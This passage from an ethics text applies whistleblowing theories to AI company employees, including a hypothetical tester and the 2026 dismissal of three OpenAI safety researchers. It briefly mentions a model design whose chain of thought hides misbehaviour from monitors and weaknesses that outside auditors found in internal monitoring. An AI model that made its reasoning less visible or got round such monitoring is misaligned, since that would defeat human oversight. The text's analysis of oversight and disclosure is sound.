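4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
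5. She has good reason to believe that going outside will bring about the necessary changes, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

De George applied these conditions strictly. Ford engineers knew in the early 1970s that the fuel tank of the Pinto could rupture in a rear-end collision. De George argued in 1981 that they had no duty to tell the public, because they had informed their managers and, in his view, an engineer has no special expertise in deciding how much safety is worth paying for. Critics can reply that drivers had a better claim to make that decision than the engineers or managers did, and could not make it without the facts.

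Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the "Right to Warn" letter. The letter also put internal channels first but, unlike De George, did not require serious harm.

In "Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing" (1996), Michael Davis argues that De George misdescribed the problem by treating the whistleblower as a rescuer. Rescuers rarely have a duty to ruin their own careers, as whistleblowers often do. Whistleblowers also seldom prevent the harm they report, and some report wrongs that injure nobody. Roger Boisjoly, for example, testified to the commission on the Challenger disaster after the astronauts had died. Davis instead argues that Boisjoly would have become a party to his employer's misleading account if he had kept quiet.

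On Davis's complicity theory, an employee must reveal what she knows, to the public or to someone suited to act for it, when all of the following are true:

1. The information comes from her work for the organisation.
2. She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong.
4. She believes that her own work will contribute to the wrong unless she speaks.
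5. She has good grounds for both beliefs.
6. Both beliefs are true.

An employee's duty to speak comes from her own part in the wrong, so she can have it even if speaking will prevent nothing. An accountant who learns of the same wrong by chance, and whose work does not support it, does not have this duty.

### Applying the theories to the tester

De George would first ask whether the model with the monitoring fault will do serious harm. The tester does not know, because that depends on whether customers such as hospitals rely on the monitoring. She has told her managers about the fault, though she may not have told them that she objects to keeping customers uninformed. Their plan deals effectively with the danger after week eight but does not protect customers before then. She hasn't raised the problem with anyone above them. De George would not yet permit her to go outside the company,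 and would tell her to put her objection in writing and take it to those above her managers.

Suppose she does this and learns that hospitals do rely on the monitoring, but the company still does not address the fault. She may then report it. Whether she is obliged to do so depends on her evidence and her chances of success. Her test records could convince an impartial observer that the fault exists, but without the company's usage data they cannot show how often it will matter.

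Davis would ask whether the company is doing something seriously wrong. Selling a model with a fault does not meet that standard, since every model has faults, but selling monitoring to hospitals while hiding that it can fail probably does. Her work contributes to this wrong if the company reassures customers by pointing to its testing, most clearly if a sales team told a hospital that the monitoring works and cited the tests she ran. She would then have a duty to correct the statement, even if she expected the hospital to keep using the model.

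The theories can also disagree. If the company had honestly overlooked the danger and its leaders would not listen, Davis might find no serious wrongdoing and so no duty to speak. De George could still find a duty, because his test is harm rather than blame. If the company lied to a customer about a fault that could not injure anyone, only Davis would be likely to find a duty.

### Proof and the cost to the speaker

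De George's requirement of documented evidence protects people from false accusations, but it is hard for employees to meet. An AI company may split its information among teams so that nobody holds all of it. The tester would need usage records that belong to someone else, and copying them could be a breach of contract or even a crime. The requirement would then excuse employees at the most secretive companies from speaking.

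In De George's defense, he requires proof only for a duty to speak, so an employee with weaker evidence may still choose to. But this defense is limited, because people who could be dismissed for speaking usually choose not to. A better defense would require less proof for a confidential report to a regulator, which can inspect the company and gather the rest.

Davis's theory has a similar difficulty, since it creates a duty only when the employee's beliefs are true, which she cannot verify before she acts. She can only ask whether she has good grounds for them, so even a careful employee will sometimes report a wrong that never happened.

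People who speak out can lose a great deal. Salvador Castro lost his job after raising concerns about a faulty incubator, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave up what he believed was most of his family's wealth. An AI developer in the United States on an employer-sponsored visa usually has at most 60 days after dismissal to find another sponsor or arrange another way to stay.

De George allows for such losses, but he gives no way to weigh them against the good that speaking would do. In an earlier calculation, a general warning cut the risk of serious harm from 2% to 1.2%. Suppose the tester thinks a report to a regulator has a one-in-four chance of promptly producing such a warning. Her report then reduces the risk by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. If serious harm means 50 deaths, she saves a tenth of a life on average. Some people would give up a career for that chance, but it would be harsh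 to blame someone who did not. If she can report confidentially, she risks so much less that silence becomes much harder to defend.

Personal sacrifice is a weaker excuse on Davis's theory. People may decline to rescue a stranger when doing so would require great sacrifice, but they may not help harm one just to avoid such a sacrifice. It is hard to decide what counts as helping. An engineer who removed a safeguard contributes to the resulting danger, but it is less clear whether the recruiter who hired her does. The theory would also excuse a well-informed bystander, yet a colleague in another department who could prevent several deaths with one safe phone call surely ought to make it, even if her work did not contribute to the danger.

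In "On Complicity Theory" (2006), A. David Kline argued that the theory could not explain why governments protect whistleblowers even though disclosures can harm companies, jobs and shareholders. The aim of preventing harm explains this easily, while a state has less reason to care whether employees keep their consciences clear. But a person can have reason to speak both to prevent harm and to avoid complicity, and most of the plausible duties for AI developers rest on some combination of the two.

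### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They had co-written a July 2025 paper arguing that reading a model's chain of thought can help detect risks, though the method is imperfect and may be fragile. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes both the paper and work that OpenAI had authorised with the outside groups METR and Redwood Research.

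Those groups had investigated the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak as OpenAI's technical contact. They also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks, ending on 11 August. METR found weaknesses in the older version it examined. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed the ones that affected the system in use, but METR did not verify this. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI might have limited the independent audit of the attack.

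The leak investigation seems to have started with an article about Astra's design that *The Information* published on 1 September. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI treated a September article about Astra as a possible leak and tried to trace its source. The article was about a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. That month, security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face attack. Some of them had set their messages to him to disappear.

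The dismissals became public on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

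The three gave their own accounts on 8 October. The table draws on NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI told them, by their own account | Their answer |
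|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR and Redwood's inquiry | It no longer trusted him because of how he communicated with METR; it gave no details and put nothing in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring | He was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it |
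| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

The researchers also published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to *The Information* or committing any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They wrote that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the case to end METR's work or restrict its access. They urged the company to keep its models open to monitoring, to honour its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, and to let its own safety researchers talk openly with others. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext and invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns.

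OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo sent before the three went public, a research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company later said it did not approve of using Signal for this purpose, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. METR declined to comment.

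In its statements up to 23 October, OpenAI did not describe the information at issue or what each person had done with it. The statements may be consistent with what Korbak says he heard, since the company may have accepted that he should talk to METR but objected to something he told METR or to the channel he used. Wang's reported explanation covers why she was able to open the executive's mailbox, but not whether she opened it after her recruiting work had ended. The disappearing messages are also ambiguous, because people use that setting both to hide leaks and for ordinary privacy, and once the messages are gone, no one can use them to show they did nothing wrong.

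The public facts are consistent with two explanations for the dismissals. OpenAI may have dismissed three employees for passing details of model designs to an outsider through an unapproved app, as it would have dismissed anyone who did so. Or it may have searched the conduct of employees it found troublesome until it found violations that it usually ignores. Evidence about how OpenAI treated other staff could help show which is right. If people with no record of pressing for outside scrutiny used Signal or kept old mailbox access and stayed in their jobs, the researchers' suspicion would become much more plausible.

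OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The two disputes suggest that OpenAI's staff and managers disagree about what staff may share with outsiders, but they do not show who was right in either case.

### Whether the law should protect disclosures to assessors

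Congressman Greg Casar responded to the dismissals at once, writing that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and promising to send it a demand for transparency. In comments that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, declined to take a firm view until he knew what information the employees had shared and with whom. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organisations, and wrote that they "probably shouldn't be" protected. He added that this did not make the dismissals right.

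There is a good case for Bullock's view of the law. Anyone can found a group and call it a safety organisation. Its staff may have friends or funders at a rival company, and they owe the public no legal duty to keep secrets. If the law protected every disclosure to such a group, companies would have little defence against an employee who leaked a training method and claimed to be giving a warning. Employees with evidence of danger can already go to the government.

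The government may not understand what employees report, however. A regulator without specialists cannot easily tell whether a new design makes a model's reasoning permanently harder to read, but outside assessors such as METR or Redwood probably could. They could also tell an employee that her fear is mistaken before anyone raises an alarm. Legislators could keep most of the advantages of both by protecting disclosures to assessors only if the assessors are on an official list. Listed assessors would have to keep technical secrets and declare their ties to other companies. Britain has a similar list of regulators to whom workers may safely report.

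The Astra design also shows why trade secrets are hard to separate from risk information. OpenAI published the finding that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour. The technique responsible could be valuable to competitors, but an assessor might need to understand it to judge whether later models will be even harder to monitor. OpenAI could let an assessor study the technique under a confidentiality agreement. An employee who sent the details over Signal without permission would take that decision away from the company, even if the recipient was trustworthy.

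### How the two theories would judge the dismissed researchers

De George's and Davis's theories are about employees who reveal something without permission. If Korbak told METR only what his job allowed, he was not a whistleblower, and the remaining question is whether OpenAI treated him fairly. If any of the three went beyond their permission, De George would ask what danger the information revealed, whether they had first objected to their managers and to people above them, and whether the recipient could do anything about the danger. Disclosing design details with no bearing on safety would fail his test.

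Davis would ask whether OpenAI was doing something seriously wrong to which the researchers' own work contributed. If OpenAI had used METR's report to reassure the public while hiding something important from METR, Korbak's work as the contact would have helped to mislead people, and he would have had a duty to reveal it. Korbak and OpenAI have not described anything like this. Neither theory would justify reading an executive's email out of curiosity, and Wang has not said that she found evidence of wrongdoing there.

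OpenAI's conduct should be judged separately. Even if the three broke its rules, it could have told each of them in writing what they had done wrong. OpenAI has reason not to publish the details of a personnel case, and publishing them might spread the secrets it wants to protect. But it could still let an independent person examine the evidence in confidence and announce whether the evidence supports the decision. Without such a review, other employees can only guess which conversations with outsiders are safe, and many will avoid conversations that OpenAI says it wants.

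### Speaking without revealing secrets

Employees can also warn the public without disclosing anything confidential. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures later passed 1,300.

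The letter reported that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, but it gave no test results and accused no particular company. A signer therefore ran little risk, especially once her employer had endorsed the letter. Low risk makes a signature weaker evidence of alarm than a resignation, but it lets many more people sign. The letter showed legislators that concern extended well beyond a few unhappy individuals, but not how close automation was or which safeguards were failing.

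Coxon spoke alone when he announced his resignation online on 7 September, after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said OpenAI's staff had not deeply internalised what was at stake for civilisation, and urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or demand different conditions. According to NPR, the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision, and lawmakers took notice of it.

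Giving up a job at one of these companies is good evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. Coxon's charges were mostly judgements about attitudes and motives, which readers could not check. Two people who stayed at Anthropic made the charges more credible. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on preventing misalignment, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

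Outsiders learn less about Anthropic from Hubinger's percentage than from his statement about the missing plan. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher already gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe, or 10% when the question specified a loss of control over AI. People could reach such a figure without knowing any company secrets. Only someone inside could say with much authority whether the company had a plan, and Hubinger could do that without describing its research.

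An employee who wants to speak this way can look for facts that are important to the public but useless to a competitor. She might say how many people work on safety, whether the company ran a test it had promised, or whether managers answered her objection. Her contract may still forbid this, so she needs legal advice first, but that ban would be much harder to defend than a ban on disclosing technical details.

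### Resigning or staying to object

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more likely to complain. A researcher's complaints have more force if managers believe that the researcher might eventually resign, but resigning without first objecting gives the company no chance to improve.

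Resigning ends a person's contribution to work she thinks is wrong. It also frees her from daily pressure to agree, and may attract attention that an internal memo would not. But she loses access to new information and any power to delay a release. Her knowledge goes out of date within months, and her replacement may care less about safety. If the most worried people all leave, those who remain may find it easier to agree.

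But people who stay can overestimate their influence. Hirschman described how officials who doubted the Vietnam War became "official dissenters" in the American government. Their colleagues expected them to object, listened politely and carried on, while the dissenters felt that they had done their part. An AI company could treat its safety researchers the same way, inviting their objections to every release but never changing a release in response. A researcher can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave and keeping a record of which objections led to a change.

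Influence depends partly on rank. The day before Coxon resigned, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing towards models that build their own successors was risky, and he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. He can do more about this risk from inside the company than a junior researcher can, but that also makes him more responsible if the company races anyway. The same week, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

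Under De George's theory, an employee should usually stay at first, because she has to try the internal channels before going outside the company. Under Davis's theory, staying is harder to justify once her work supports a serious wrong, but leaving quietly does not fulfil her duty. If customers still rely on tests she ran, her past work will keep misleading them after she has gone.

The tester has little reason to resign over the eight-week delay alone. Her managers accept her result, and by staying she can press them to warn customers, ask for the usage records and check that the repair works. If they ordered her to assure a hospital that the monitoring was reliable, she should refuse, even if she lost her job for it. If they then got someone else to give the assurance, she would still have to consider telling the hospital or a regulator that it was false.
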